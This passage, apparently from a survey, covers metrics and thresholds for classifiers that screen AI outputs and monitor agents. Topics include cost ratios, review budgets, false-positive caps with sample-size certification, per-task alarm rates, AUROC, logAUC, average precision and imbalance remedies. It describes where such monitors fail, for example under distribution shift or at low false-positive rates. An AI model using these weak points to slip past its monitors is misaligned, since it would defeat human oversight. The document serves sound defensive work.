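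Millard and colleagues discuss this problem for two common ways of plotting a model's usefulness. Decision curves, which are popular in medicine, hold the cost of a miss constant as the threshold changes. Brier curves, a type of cost curve, hold the sum of the two costs constant. At any single threshold, the same model is best on both curves. The best model can differ between the two curves when someone combines results across thresholds. Millard and colleagues show that neither assumption is true in general. In prostate screening, for example, both costs change with the patient's age.

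The area under a cost curve is also an average, and it treats every value of x as equally likely. At a base rate of 0.01%, half of the x-axis corresponds to a miss being more than 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who ranks classifiers by this area therefore assumes a 50% chance that the ratio is that high.

Even when the distribution of costs is agreed, which classifier is better can depend on how the operator sets the threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree over an even spread of relative costs. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the average losses are 0.510 for naive Bayes and 0.375 for the tree. If the operator treats the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold according to the costs, the losses are 0.328 and 0.231. But if the operator uses the costs to decide what share of cases to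 flag, naive Bayes does better, with a loss of 0.188 compared with 0.248 for the tree. This last method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be accurate as probabilities.

### Planning for the worst case

Operators who would rather not assign probabilities to costs can use minimax cost or minimax regret. Under minimax cost, the operator chooses the threshold with the lowest worst-case cost. Under minimax regret, the operator chooses the threshold with the lowest worst-case regret, where regret at a given cost ratio is the threshold's cost minus the cost of the best available threshold at that ratio.

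For ratios from 100 to 10,000, the figures in false-alarm units are:

| Threshold | Cost at k = 100 | Cost at k = 1,000 | Cost at k = 10,000 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,500 | 40,500 | 400,500 | 300,500 |
| Middle | 7,000 | 25,000 | 205,000 | 105,000 |
| Loose | 50,500 | 55,000 | 100,000 | 46,000 |

Every threshold has its highest cost at k = 10,000, so an operator who follows minimax cost chooses the loose threshold. The operator is acting as if the highest ratio were certain, so whoever sets the upper limit of the range determines the choice. If nobody can rule out a ratio of a million, flagging everything has the lowest worst-case cost.

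Minimax regret also accounts for wasted false alarms. The highest regret always occurs at one end of the range, so the operator only has to check the two ends. The loose threshold has its largest regret at k = 100, where it costs 50,500 and the strict one costs 4,500, a difference of 46,000. The middle threshold has its largest regret at k = 10,000, where it costs 105,000 more than the loose one. The loose threshold is again the best choice because it has the smallest maximum regret.

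The two rules lead to different thresholds if the upper limit on the ratio is 5,000. Minimax cost still selects the loose threshold, which costs 75,000 at that ratio, compared with 105,000 for the middle one. Minimax regret selects the middle threshold because its maximum regret is now only 30,000.

With the original limits, the operator could reduce the maximum regret to about 32,500 by applying the loose threshold to a random 69% of outputs and the middle threshold to the rest. This would have the same drawback for users as before.

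Minimax regret still depends on judgment, because it gives the most weight to the ends of a range that somebody chose, however unlikely those ends are. It also treats an extra unit of cost as equally regrettable whether it comes from annoyed users or from an unsafe output. Regret is measured against the best available threshold, so adding a new threshold can change which of the others is chosen, even if the new one is not.

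### A fixed number of reviews

Operators who send flagged outputs to human reviewers often face a more immediate limit, which is how many outputs the reviewers can read. Provost and Fawcett call this workforce utilization. If reviewers can read K outputs, the operator maximizes recall subject to

catches + false alarms ≤ K

Suppose the reviewers can read about 5,100 of the million outputs. The loose threshold flags about 50,100, which is more than they can read. The middle one flags about 5,080, and the strict one would leave most of their time unused. With this review limit, the operator would therefore choose the middle threshold, whereas minimax regret led to the loose one. The operator doesn't have to estimate a cost ratio and can check at any time whether the limit is being met.

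But whoever decided how many reviewers to hire has still made a judgement about the costs of errors. A budget of 5,100 implies that a miss is worth between 225 and 3,000 false alarms, even if the manager who approved it was thinking about salaries rather than errors. If the company believes in a cost ratio that justifies a larger budget, it should hire more reviewers or find a cheaper way to check flagged outputs.

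A fixed budget also works poorly when traffic changes. If the number of outputs doubles and the mix stays the same, 5,100 reviews are no longer enough for the middle threshold. The operator could mix the middle and strict thresholds, but recall would fall from 80% to about 69%. Provost and Fawcett point out that a change in the number of cases can even change which classifier is best.

A sudden attack that makes 10,000 of the million outputs unsafe is worse. The strict threshold alone flags about 6,500 outputs, which exceeds the fixed review budget, so the operator has to raise the threshold further. At least 4,900 unsafe outputs then go unreviewed. Under the cost theory, a higher base rate is instead a reason to lower the threshold.

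### A cap on the false positive rate

The operator can also cap the false positive rate and look for the highest recall within that cap. This is called the Neyman-Pearson criterion. On a ROC plot, the operator draws a vertical line at the cap and takes the point where it meets the hull. Of the three thresholds, the strict one is best with a cap of 0.05%, and the middle one is best with a cap of 0.5%.

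*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives a small example of how capping the share of safe cases flagged differs from minimizing total errors. Safe and unsafe cases are equally common, and a threshold of 1 gives the fewest errors overall but flags 15.9% of the safe cases. Keeping that share to 5% requires raising the threshold to 1.65. If the scores of the two classes form bell curves of the same shape centred on 0 and 2, the higher threshold lowers recall from about 84% to 64%.

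An operator who caps the false alarm rate treats false alarms below the cap as harmless and those above it as unacceptable, however many misses they would prevent. A cap of 0.05% leads to the strict threshold even if a miss is as bad as a million false alarms. The cap also stays the same when unsafe outputs become more common, even though more false alarms are then easier to justify. Round numbers such as 1% or 5% are especially suspect as caps when unsafe outputs are this rare.

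A cap on the false-alarm rate is attractive because checking it requires only safe outputs, which are plentiful. Every rule that weighs misses against false alarms also needs an estimate of recall, which is much harder to get.

### How many safe outputs certify a cap

Suppose an operator wants a classifier to flag at most 5% of safe outputs, and sets the threshold so that it flags exactly 5% of 1,000 safe test outputs. The false positive rate across all safe outputs will still be above 5% about half the time, by chance. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns about this and recommends methods that keep that rate below the cap with high probability.

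*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) introduces such a method, which works with any classifier that produces scores. The operator scores a set of safe outputs that were not used in training and takes one of those scores as the threshold. The classifier then flags only outputs that score strictly above it.

Let α be the cap and δ the chance of breaking it that the operator will accept. Imagine the cutoff that would flag exactly a share α of all safe outputs. Each of the n outputs set aside has a probability of 1 − α of scoring below this cutoff. If the operator uses the highest of the n scores as the threshold, it is too low only if all n fall below the cutoff. The probability of that is (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be no more than δ. Taking logarithms gives

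n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% cap and 95% confidence, both α and δ are 0.05, and n must be at least 59. At the same confidence, a 10% cap requires 29 safe outputs, a 0.5% cap requires 598, and a 0.05% cap requires about 5,990. For small caps at 95% confidence, n is close to 3 / α. An operator with fewer safe outputs has to collect more, accept a higher cap or accept less confidence, because if a threshold at the highest score can't guarantee the cap at the chosen confidence, no lower threshold can.

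A certificate from the smallest possible sample is expensive in recall. With 59 safe outputs and the highest score as the threshold, the true false positive rate will average about 1.7%, far below the 5% that the operator was willing to accept. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the general formula for using the j-th lowest of the n scores:

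chance of breaking the cap = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − α)ⁱ × αⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from j to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. The sum is the probability that at least j of the scores fall below the cutoff. The operator chooses the smallest j for which this probability is at most δ.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses an equivalent rule for monitors of language models and agents. With a 5% cap and 100 safe cases, the rule allows at most one to score above the threshold. With the same cap and 372 safe cases, it allows 11, or about 3%. With a cap of 0.05%, the rule requires roughly 9,500 safe cases before it allows even one above the threshold.

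The guarantee holds however few samples are used to train the classifier, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes. More training data can improve recall, which the cap doesn't ensure. Even a useless classifier can meet the cap, because a threshold so high that the classifier never flags anything gives a false positive rate of zero.

Coarse scores can accidentally lead to a threshold that flags nothing. Suppose a classifier rates outputs from 1 to 10 and gives a safe output a 10. An operator who flags only outputs that score above the highest score given to a safe output can't flag anything, because no output can score above 10.

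Mislabelled outputs cause a related problem. At a base rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 5,990 outputs has a 45% chance of containing at least one unsafe output. That output may well have the highest score, in which case it sets the threshold if the operator assumes that the whole sample is safe. The cap still holds, but the classifier misses more unsafe outputs than necessary. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the standard method is too cautious with mislabelled data and proposes a correction that lowers the threshold.

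More seriously, the guarantee assumes that the safe outputs in the sample are independent and come from the same population as those in deployment. When that assumption fails, the share of safe outputs flagged can exceed the cap. In one test, thresholds that Gao had certified for a 10% cap flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of safe cases. The guarantee also covers only one choice of threshold, so an operator who recalibrates every month at 95% confidence should expect to exceed the cap about once in 20 months.

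### A cap needs a unit

Because error rates per step and per run can differ so much, a cap of 5% means little until the operator says 5% of what. A monitor that checks an agent ten times during a task and wrongly flags 5% of safe checks will wrongly flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, of safe tasks if the errors are independent. Gao gives the general formula, in which p is the rate per check and n the number of checks:

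rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 checks, the false alarm rate per task is 64.2% if errors are independent. Errors on one task rarely are, because a feature that looks suspicious at one step often looks suspicious at the next. Without an assumption about dependence, the rate for ten checks can be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks trigger a false alarm at every check, to 50%, if no task triggers more than one.

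The operator could keep the rate per task below 5% in all these cases by capping the rate per check at 0.5%. This cap may be much stricter than necessary, and certifying that the rate meets it would take 598 independent safe checks, with ten checks from one task not counting as ten independent ones.

Certifying the task directly is simpler. The operator records the highest score each safe task reaches and applies the sample-size formula to these maximum scores. For a 5% cap per task, 59 independent safe tasks are enough, however many checks each one contains. Gao sets thresholds this way and defines the unit as the item for which an alarm counts against the budget, such as a request or a whole task.

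A chatbot company may need to measure false alarms per user. At the strict threshold, the false positive rate is 0.05% per output, but a user who receives 1,000 safe answers in a year has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. That may be acceptable if each flag triggers a brief automatic check. But if one flag can suspend an account, the operator should set the cap on false alarms per user and per year.

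An average over all users can also hide large differences between them. Suppose chemists receive 1% of the answers, and the classifier flags 2% of their safe answers but only 0.03% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is just under 0.05%, so the classifier meets the cap even though chemists get more than 60 times as many false alarms per answer as other users. The operator could set a separate cap for chemists, but certifying that the classifier meets a 0.05% cap for them would require testing it on about 5,990 safe answers to chemists.

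## Metrics that judge the ranking of outputs

Every rule for setting a threshold needs a judgement about costs, a review budget or a cap on false alarms. A developer who is still comparing classifiers may have none of these, because several operators may use the same classifier, each with its own threshold. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) says that some researchers in this position choose costs for convenience, for example by counting every error equally, while others average performance over many possible thresholds. Averaging over thresholds amounts to judging how the classifier ranks outputs from most to least suspicious, since a threshold only determines where the operator cuts that list.

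If one classifier has higher recall than another at every false positive rate, it is the better choice at any cost ratio. This is uncommon. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every false positive rate. When ROC curves cross, any average over a curve depends on how much weight each part gets, and the metrics below differ mainly in this weighting.

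### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random unsafe output scores above a random safe one. For a test set with U unsafe and S safe outputs,

AUROC = (pairs in which the unsafe output scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (U × S)

Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, use an equivalent formula:

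AUROC = 1 − average of f(t) over the unsafe outputs

Here t is the score of an unsafe output and f(t) is the share of safe outputs that score higher.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate and requires no choices from the user, so two researchers with the same data get the same number. This helps explain its popularity. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate ...*, estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year used it.

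Developers should calculate AUROC from the original scores. A classifier that only answers yes or no, with recall r and false positive rate f, has an AUROC of (1 + r − f) / 2. In the earlier example, someone who kept only the flags from the strict threshold would calculate an AUROC of 0.80, which is much lower than the AUROC of the full ranking.

### Two classifiers with crossing curves

The example classifier has recalls of 60%, 80% and 95% at false positive rates of 0.05%, 0.5% and 5%. Joining these points and the two corners of the ROC plot with straight lines divides the area into four trapezoids (the first is a triangle). Multiplying each one's width by its average height gives

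0.0005 × 0.30 + 0.0045 × 0.70 + 0.045 × 0.875 + 0.95 × 0.975 ≈ 0.969

The last term, 0.926, is about 96% of the total. It comes entirely from false positive rates above 5%, where an operator with a million outputs would get more than 50,000 false alarms.

Suppose another classifier has recalls of 20%, 70% and 99% at the same three false positive rates. Its AUROC is higher, at about 0.985, but at the strict threshold it catches only 20 of the 100 unsafe outputs, while the original catches 60.

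The rival's advantage comes from the bottom of the ranking. In the original ranking, an unsafe output has on average 3.1% of the safe outputs above it, or about 31,000, and this 3.1% is the gap between the original's AUROC and a perfect score. The original has five unsafe outputs below the loose threshold, while the rival has only one. If the original's five are spread evenly among the safe outputs there, as the straight line assumes, they account for about 84% of the gap.

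Whether this is worth having depends on the cost ratio. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs k, the rival's three thresholds cost 500 + 80k, 5,000 + 30k and 50,000 + k. When each classifier uses its lowest-cost threshold, the original costs less if k is below about 2,370. Above that, the rival costs less until k is so high that the operator should flag everything. A developer who selects the rival for its AUROC therefore makes the right choice only for operators who consider misses extremely costly.

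Real detectors can also combine a high AUROC with poor alerts, as Abbasi and colleagues found for hijacked agents.

### Metrics for the top of the ranking

Partial AUROC covers only false positive rates that the operator might accept. If the highest acceptable rate is F, then

partial AUROC = (area under the ROC curve from 0 to F) / F

Dividing by F turns the area into the average recall over the range. With F at 5%, the original scores 0.85 and the rival 0.80, which reverses the AUROC result. But this depends on the choice of F, and the rival scores higher once F exceeds about 11.7%. Even with F at 5%, nine-tenths of the weight goes to false positive rates above 0.5%.

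Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, deal with this by putting the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale. They credit the metric, which they call logAUC, to Anthropic. They report ordinary AUROC by default and use logAUC for very strong classifiers, as a less noisy measure of performance at the low false positive rates that matter in deployment. If r(f) is the recall at false positive rate f,

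logAUC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ r(f) / f df, from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1

Dividing by f makes the range from 0.1% to 1% count as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The factor in front makes a perfect score equal to 1. The original scores 0.81 and the rival 0.69.

The range may still be too high when unsafe outputs are very rare. The strict threshold's false positive rate of 0.05% is below it. At a base rate of 0.01%, a classifier that catches every unsafe output at a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of only 9%. An operator could lower the range, but would need more safe test outputs, because a false positive rate of 0.1% on 1,000 safe outputs corresponds to a single false alarm.

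Recall at a fixed false positive rate is r(F), one point on the curve. It suits an operator with a cap on false alarms. According to the audit by Abbasi and colleagues, the evaluation of LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards for agents, includes recall at a false positive rate of 1%. In the running example, recall at that rate is 82% for the original and 73% for the rival, by straight-line interpolation. But a rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 false alarms for at most 100 unsafe outputs caught, so this operator should ask for recall at a much lower rate. At such a low rate, the result depends on very few safe outputs. In a test set with 10,000 safe outputs, the five or six that score highest determine recall at 0.05%.

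Precision among the top K suits an operator whose reviewers can read K outputs:

precision among the top K = (unsafe outputs among the K highest scores) / K

If K is 560, reviewers see 60 unsafe outputs with the original and about 20 with the rival, for precisions of 10.7% and 3.6%. The highest possible precision is 17.9%, because only 100 outputs are unsafe. For a given test set and K, this metric ranks classifiers in the same order as recall among the top K, since both depend only on the number of unsafe outputs caught. Results from different test sets are hard to compare, because finding 60 unsafe outputs among the top 560 is much easier when the test set has 2,000 outputs and half are unsafe.

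### Average precision and the base rate

Average precision covers the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. As the threshold falls, each increase in recall is multiplied by the precision at that point:

average precision = Σ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) × precisionᵢ, summed from the strictest threshold to the loosest

Recall rises only when the threshold passes an unsafe output. If there are no ties, average precision is therefore the mean of the precisions at each unsafe output. Suppose three outputs are ranked unsafe, safe, unsafe. The precision is 1 at the first unsafe output and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. Many papers use the name AUPRC, which stands for the area under the precision-recall curve. Average precision is an estimate of that area.

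Average precision, calculated from only the three example thresholds and one that flags everything, is 0.068 for the original and 0.015 for the rival. A random ranking would have an average precision close to the base rate, 0.0001, so the original does almost 700 times better than chance, even though both values look very low next to an AUROC above 0.96.

Average precision depends heavily on the base rate, so a change in the base rate can change which classifier scores higher. If half of the test outputs were unsafe, the same recalls and false positive rates would give the original an average precision of 0.966 and the rival 0.977. The rival would score higher because, when unsafe outputs are this common, false alarms have little effect on precision until there are a great many of them. Evaluations often use such mixes. In the eleven studies of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited,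 attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

A developer can correct for this without collecting a new test set. Abbasi and colleagues use a method by Siblini and colleagues, which replaces the precision in the test set with the precision at a stated base rate b:

average precision at b = Σ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) × b × rᵢ / (b × rᵢ + (1 − b) × fᵢ)

The method is called calibrated average precision, although it does not measure whether the scores are calibrated as probabilities. It uses every unsafe output in the test set, whatever the base rate. A developer who instead simulated a low base rate by discarding unsafe outputs would lose most of the evidence about recall.

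The formula assumes that only the base rate differs between the test and deployment. Its estimate is also unreliable when the test has too few safe outputs. Suppose a threshold catches 60% of unsafe outputs and flags none of 1,000 safe ones. The formula then gives a precision of 100% at any base rate. But a classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.3% would produce no false alarms in about 5% of such tests, and its precision at a base rate of 0.01% would be about 2%.

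Here are the results for both classifiers:

| Metric | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.969 | 0.985 |
| Partial AUROC up to 5% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| logAUC, 0.1% to 10% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.05% | 60% | 20% |
| Precision among the top 560 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Average precision, base rate 0.01% | 0.068 | 0.015 |
| Average precision, base rate 50% | 0.966 | 0.977 |

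### Hand's objection to AUROC

Statisticians have long known that AUROC can mislead when ROC curves cross. Hand argued that its more basic flaw is that it implies different error costs for different classifiers.

His argument starts from the fact that each cost ratio has its own cheapest threshold, so an average over thresholds is also an average over cost ratios. Suppose someone picks an output at random, uses its score as the threshold, and assumes the cost ratio for which that threshold is cheapest. If the costs of a miss and a false alarm always add up to 1, the expected cost per output is

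2 × b × (1 − b) × (1 − AUROC)

Choosing the classifier with the highest AUROC is therefore the same as minimizing this expected cost. But the cost ratio that corresponds to a given score depends on the classifier, so the expected cost is averaged over different cost ratios for each classifier. Hand likens this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

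In both example classifiers, about 95% of outputs score below the loose threshold. The straight line that represents these outputs corresponds to the cost ratio at which flagging everything costs the same as using the loose threshold. That ratio is about 190,000 for the original and about 950,000 for the rival. AUROC thus compares the original's cost, mostly at a ratio of 190,000, with the rival's cost, mostly at 950,000, even though a missed set of weapon instructions does the same harm whichever classifier missed it.

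Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes the distribution of costs in advance. Let c be M / (M + A), where M is the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. If L(c) is the cost of the classifier's cheapest threshold, L₀(c) the cost of the cheaper trivial policy (flagging everything or nothing), and u(c) the weight on each value of c, then

H = 1 − ∫ L(c) × u(c) dc / ∫ L₀(c) × u(c) dc

A perfect classifier scores 1 and a useless one 0. Hand wants researchers to choose u(c) from what they know about the problem, and also to report a default version so that others can compare results. His default is the Beta(2,2) distribution, u(c) = 6c(1 − c), which peaks where both errors cost the same. He acknowledges that this choice is arbitrary.

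The H measure's original default weighting is a poor choice for rare unsafe outputs. At a base rate of 0.01%, it puts about 97% of the weight on cost ratios below 8.3, where the original classifier does no better than flagging nothing. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) proposed a new default after researchers with base rates of 2.4% and 0.032% contacted Hand about such unbalanced problems. The new default peaks at the cost ratio (1 − b) / b, where b is the base rate, which is 9,999 in the example.

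The peak is misleading because the distribution around it is very wide. Its formula implies that, at a base rate of 0.01%, half of the weight is on cost ratios below about 2.4, and about 80% is on ratios below 8.3. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also provide a setting that narrows the distribution around a user's best guess. An operator whose best guess is 1,000 would have to raise this setting from its default of 3 to about 10,000 to put 90% of the weight on ratios between about 590 and 1,620.

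### The reply to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject Hand's assumption that the operator always uses the cheapest threshold. They consider it too optimistic, since the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. In their version, the threshold is again the score of a random output, but the costs are independent of it. They use the same quantity as the horizontal axis of a cost curve, which combines costs and base rate, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The expected cost, as a share of the maximum, is then

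(1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

This distribution of costs is the same for every classifier, so the inconsistency Hand identified disappears. A perfect ranking still has an expected loss of 1/4, because a threshold chosen at random is often bad.

Flach and colleagues also point out that the H-measure is closely related to the area under the cost curve. They see no strong justification for the two differences, which are that the H-measure depends on the base rate and uses a Beta distribution instead of a uniform one.

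Hand and Anagnostopoulos replied in 2013 that AUROC can be coherent but is still inappropriate. They accept that it applies the same standard to every classifier if the operator decides what share of outputs to flag, as in medical screening with limited staff. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average recall is

b / 2 + (1 − b) × AUROC

At a base rate of 0.01%, this metric is almost exactly AUROC. But using it means assuming that the operator is as likely to flag nearly everything as hardly anything, which they think is rarely, if ever, true.

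For rare unsafe outputs, this objection matters more than the one about coherence. Someone who considered every flagged share equally likely would expect a 95% chance of flagging more than 50,000 of the million outputs, and only about a 0.5% chance of staying within the earlier budget of 5,100 reviews. Flach and colleagues show that AUROC is a consistent average, but most of that average covers thresholds that an operator with this budget would never use. The H-measure's default weights have the opposite problem, because they mostly cover cost ratios at which the operator wouldn't use a classifier.

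### AUROC or average precision

The second dispute is whether average precision is the better metric when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that precision-recall curves are more informative than ROC curves for imbalanced data. The usual reason is that a ROC curve looks the same at any base rate. The example classifier's ROC curve would be identical whether 100 or 100,000 of the million outputs were unsafe, so it doesn't show that nine in ten flags at the strict threshold are false, which precision measures directly.

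McDermott and colleagues agree that precision-recall curves can be useful for communicating results, but they dispute that this makes the area under the curve a better metric for choosing between models. They found this claim in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim.

Their main argument is mathematical. With g(t) as the share of all outputs that score above t,

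average precision = 1 − (1 − b) × average of f(t) / g(t) over the unsafe outputs

This formula differs from the one for AUROC in the factor 1 − b and the division by g(t). The factor is the same for every classifier on a given dataset, so the division is the important change. It makes false alarms count for more when the classifier flags few outputs. The original classifier flags about 560 outputs at the strict threshold and 50,100 at the loose one, so f(t) has about 90 times as much weight at the strict threshold.

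McDermott and colleagues also show how much each metric improves when a single mistake is corrected by swapping an unsafe output with the safe output ranked immediately above it. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, about 0.00000001 in the example. Its effect on average precision depends on position. Correcting a mistake in the top two outputs adds 0.005, while moving the 80th unsafe output from position 5,001 to position 5,000 adds only about 0.00000003.

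They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on the intended use. They recommend average precision when false alarms are expensive and people follow up only the most promising cases, as when chemists select molecules for costly experiments. They recommend AUROC when misses do great harm, and also when nobody knows how people will use the model, because there is then no reason to prefer correcting one ranking error over another.

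The example supports the recommendation to use AUROC when misses are costly. At a cost ratio of 10,000, the original classifier costs 100,000 units at its best threshold and the rival costs 60,000. AUROC is higher for the cheaper classifier, but average precision at the true base rate is not. The recommendation to use AUROC when the classifier's use is unknown is less convincing, because giving every swap the same weight is still a choice about costs. In the example, that choice favours operators with cost ratios above 2,370.

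Optimizing for average precision may also widen differences between groups of users or topics. McDermott and colleagues prove that if unsafe cases are rare enough in one group, and the model's scores are calibrated for that group, the correction that most raises average precision is almost always in the other group. In simulations with two groups whose base rates were 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose the change that most improved either AUROC or average precision. Choosing by average precision favoured the group with the higher base rate, and with one method it lowered AUROC in the other group. Tests on four real datasets gave weaker and mixed results, although the bias grew with the difference between the groups' base rates.

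If unsafe AI answers are much more common in cybersecurity than in biology, a developer who selects classifiers by average precision may mostly improve detection in cybersecurity, even if the biology cases are more dangerous. Calculating average precision separately for each topic would reveal this.

### Matching the metric to what is unknown

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing thresholds by a method that fits the available information about costs and base rates, and then comparing the expected losses. The same principle can guide the choice of a ranking metric:

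| What the operator can say | Suitable metric |
|---|---|
| The cost ratio lies in a certain range | H-measure with its weight on that range |
| The false positive rate must stay below a cap | Recall at the cap |
| The cap is uncertain by a factor of ten or more | logAUC over the possible caps |
| The cap is uncertain within a narrow range | Partial AUROC over that range |
| Reviewers can read a fixed number of outputs | Precision among the top K |
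| False alarms are expensive and the base rate is roughly known | Average precision at that base rate |
| Any share of outputs is equally likely to be flagged | AUROC |

Few operators of output classifiers are in the position described in the last row, because even those who can't estimate the cost ratio usually know that blocking half of all answers is unacceptable.

These metrics do not test calibration, because they depend only on the order of the scores. If a developer squares the odds a classifier gives every output, every number in the comparison above stays the same. But an operator who applied a low threshold to the squared odds would miss more unsafe outputs, as explained earlier.

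A classifier that ranks outputs well still needs a threshold, which the operator has to set using safe outputs from deployment. To calculate recall at a false positive rate of 0.05%, a developer finds the threshold that flags 0.05% of the safe outputs in the test set, but the same threshold may flag 0.2% of safe outputs in real traffic.

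## Experiments on training with few positives

A training set with few unsafe outputs gives a classifier little to learn from, so it may rank outputs poorly. Most of the standard remedies for this imbalance raise every score, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, so experiments are needed to test whether they also improve the ranking.

### What each remedy does to the scores

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing log loss, also called cross-entropy. If a classifier gives an output a probability q of being unsafe, the loss is −ln q when the output is unsafe and −ln(1 − q) when it is safe. A developer who uses class weights multiplies the loss on unsafe outputs by a factor w. For outputs with a true probability p of being unsafe, the average loss is then

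−w × p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

It is lowest when

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

A classifier that fits the data perfectly therefore gives odds that are w times too high, but it still ranks outputs in the same order.

Oversampling adds copies of unsafe examples. Having w copies of each gives the same loss as weighting each by w, but training takes longer. Undersampling discards safe examples. Keeping a random one in w of them also raises the odds that an example is unsafe by a factor of w, but it loses data.

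The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), published in 2002, adds new examples instead of copies. It treats each example as a list of numbers, takes an unsafe example xᵢ and one of its five nearest unsafe neighbours xⱼ, and places a new example on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ × (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Two texts have no midpoint, so a developer who screens AI answers would have to interpolate between a model's internal representations of them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work showing that the new points generally don't follow the same distribution as the real ones.

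Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for finding objects in images, gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. If pₜ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, then

focal loss = −(1 − pₜ)^γ × ln pₜ

Focal loss multiplies log loss by (1 − pₜ)^γ, where pₜ is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. Developers often add a class weight. Without that weight, focal loss is ordinary log loss when γ is 0. When γ is 2, the factor is 0.25 for an example with pₜ at 50% and 0.0001 for one at 99%, so thousands of easy safe outputs add very little to the total loss. Focal loss also distorts probabilities. With γ at 2 and no class weight, the loss for outputs with a true risk of 0.26% is lowest when the classifier scores them at 10%.

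Threshold moving leaves the training data and the loss alone and changes only the score at which the classifier flags an output.

Suppose 3.6% of the training examples are unsafe and a developer resamples them until the share is 20%. The odds rise from 0.036 / 0.964 to 0.2 / 0.8, a factor of about 6.7. If a classifier trained on the resampled data gives a score of 50%, the odds correction described earlier converts it to odds of 1 to 6.7 in the original data, or a probability of about 13%. If both this classifier and the original one had learned the true probabilities, lowering the original classifier's threshold from 50% to 13% would flag the same outputs as using the new classifier with a threshold of 50%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the new classifier's score of 50% would mean a probability of about 0.04%.

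### Reweighting compared with moving the threshold

In *Training Cost-Sensitive Neural Networks with Methods Addressing the Class Imbalance Problem*, Zhou and Liu (2006) trained neural networks with one hidden layer of ten units on 12 two-class datasets. They drew error costs at random, up to a ratio of ten to one, and resampled the data in proportion to these costs. Compared with a network that ignored costs, threshold moving reduced the cost of errors by 26% on average, oversampling by 11%, SMOTE by 7% and undersampling by 4.5%.

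The gap was much wider on the two most imbalanced datasets, both about thyroid disease, in which the rarer class made up 9.3% and 4.8% of examples. Threshold moving reduced costs by about 17% on both, while the three resampling methods raised them by 28% to 72%. On the first dataset, undersampling reduced high-cost errors by 36% but raised total errors to more than five times their original number. Threshold moving reduced high-cost errors by 42% and raised total errors by only half. Zhou and Liu's undersampling removed redundant and borderline examples first, so random undersampling might have given different results.

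Zhao (2008), in *Instance weighting versus threshold adjusting for cost-sensitive classification*, found that weighting examples and adjusting the threshold gave similar results for naive Bayes, logistic regression and neural networks, but very different ones for decision trees and rule learners. This makes sense because weights can change how a tree splits the data as well as the probability at the end of each branch. In a small test on an artificial problem with five classes, Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, found that two methods based on estimated probabilities beat a decision tree trained on weighted examples.

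### Calibration after resampling

Doctors often act directly on a predicted probability, so medical statisticians have studied how resampling changes it. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression to predict malignancy in 3,369 women with tumours in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling. Balancing the classes made the predicted odds of malignancy 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. The odds formula gives a factor of 4.2.

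Resampling the training data had very similar effects on recall and false alarms to training on the original data and lowering the threshold from 50% to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in that data. At the 50% threshold, recall was about 30% for the models trained on the original data and around 70% for those trained on balanced data.

The same team ran simulations in which as few as 1% of cases were positive. Models trained on the original data never had a lower median AUROC than those trained on resampled data. But with 1% positives, their median recall at a threshold of 50% was zero, which may be why many developers think they need to rebalance. Balancing the classes made the predicted odds at least 90 times too high. Multiplying all the odds by a fitted constant corrected this in almost every scenario. The exception was a model with 24 predictors trained on only about 25 positive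 and 25 negative cases after undersampling.

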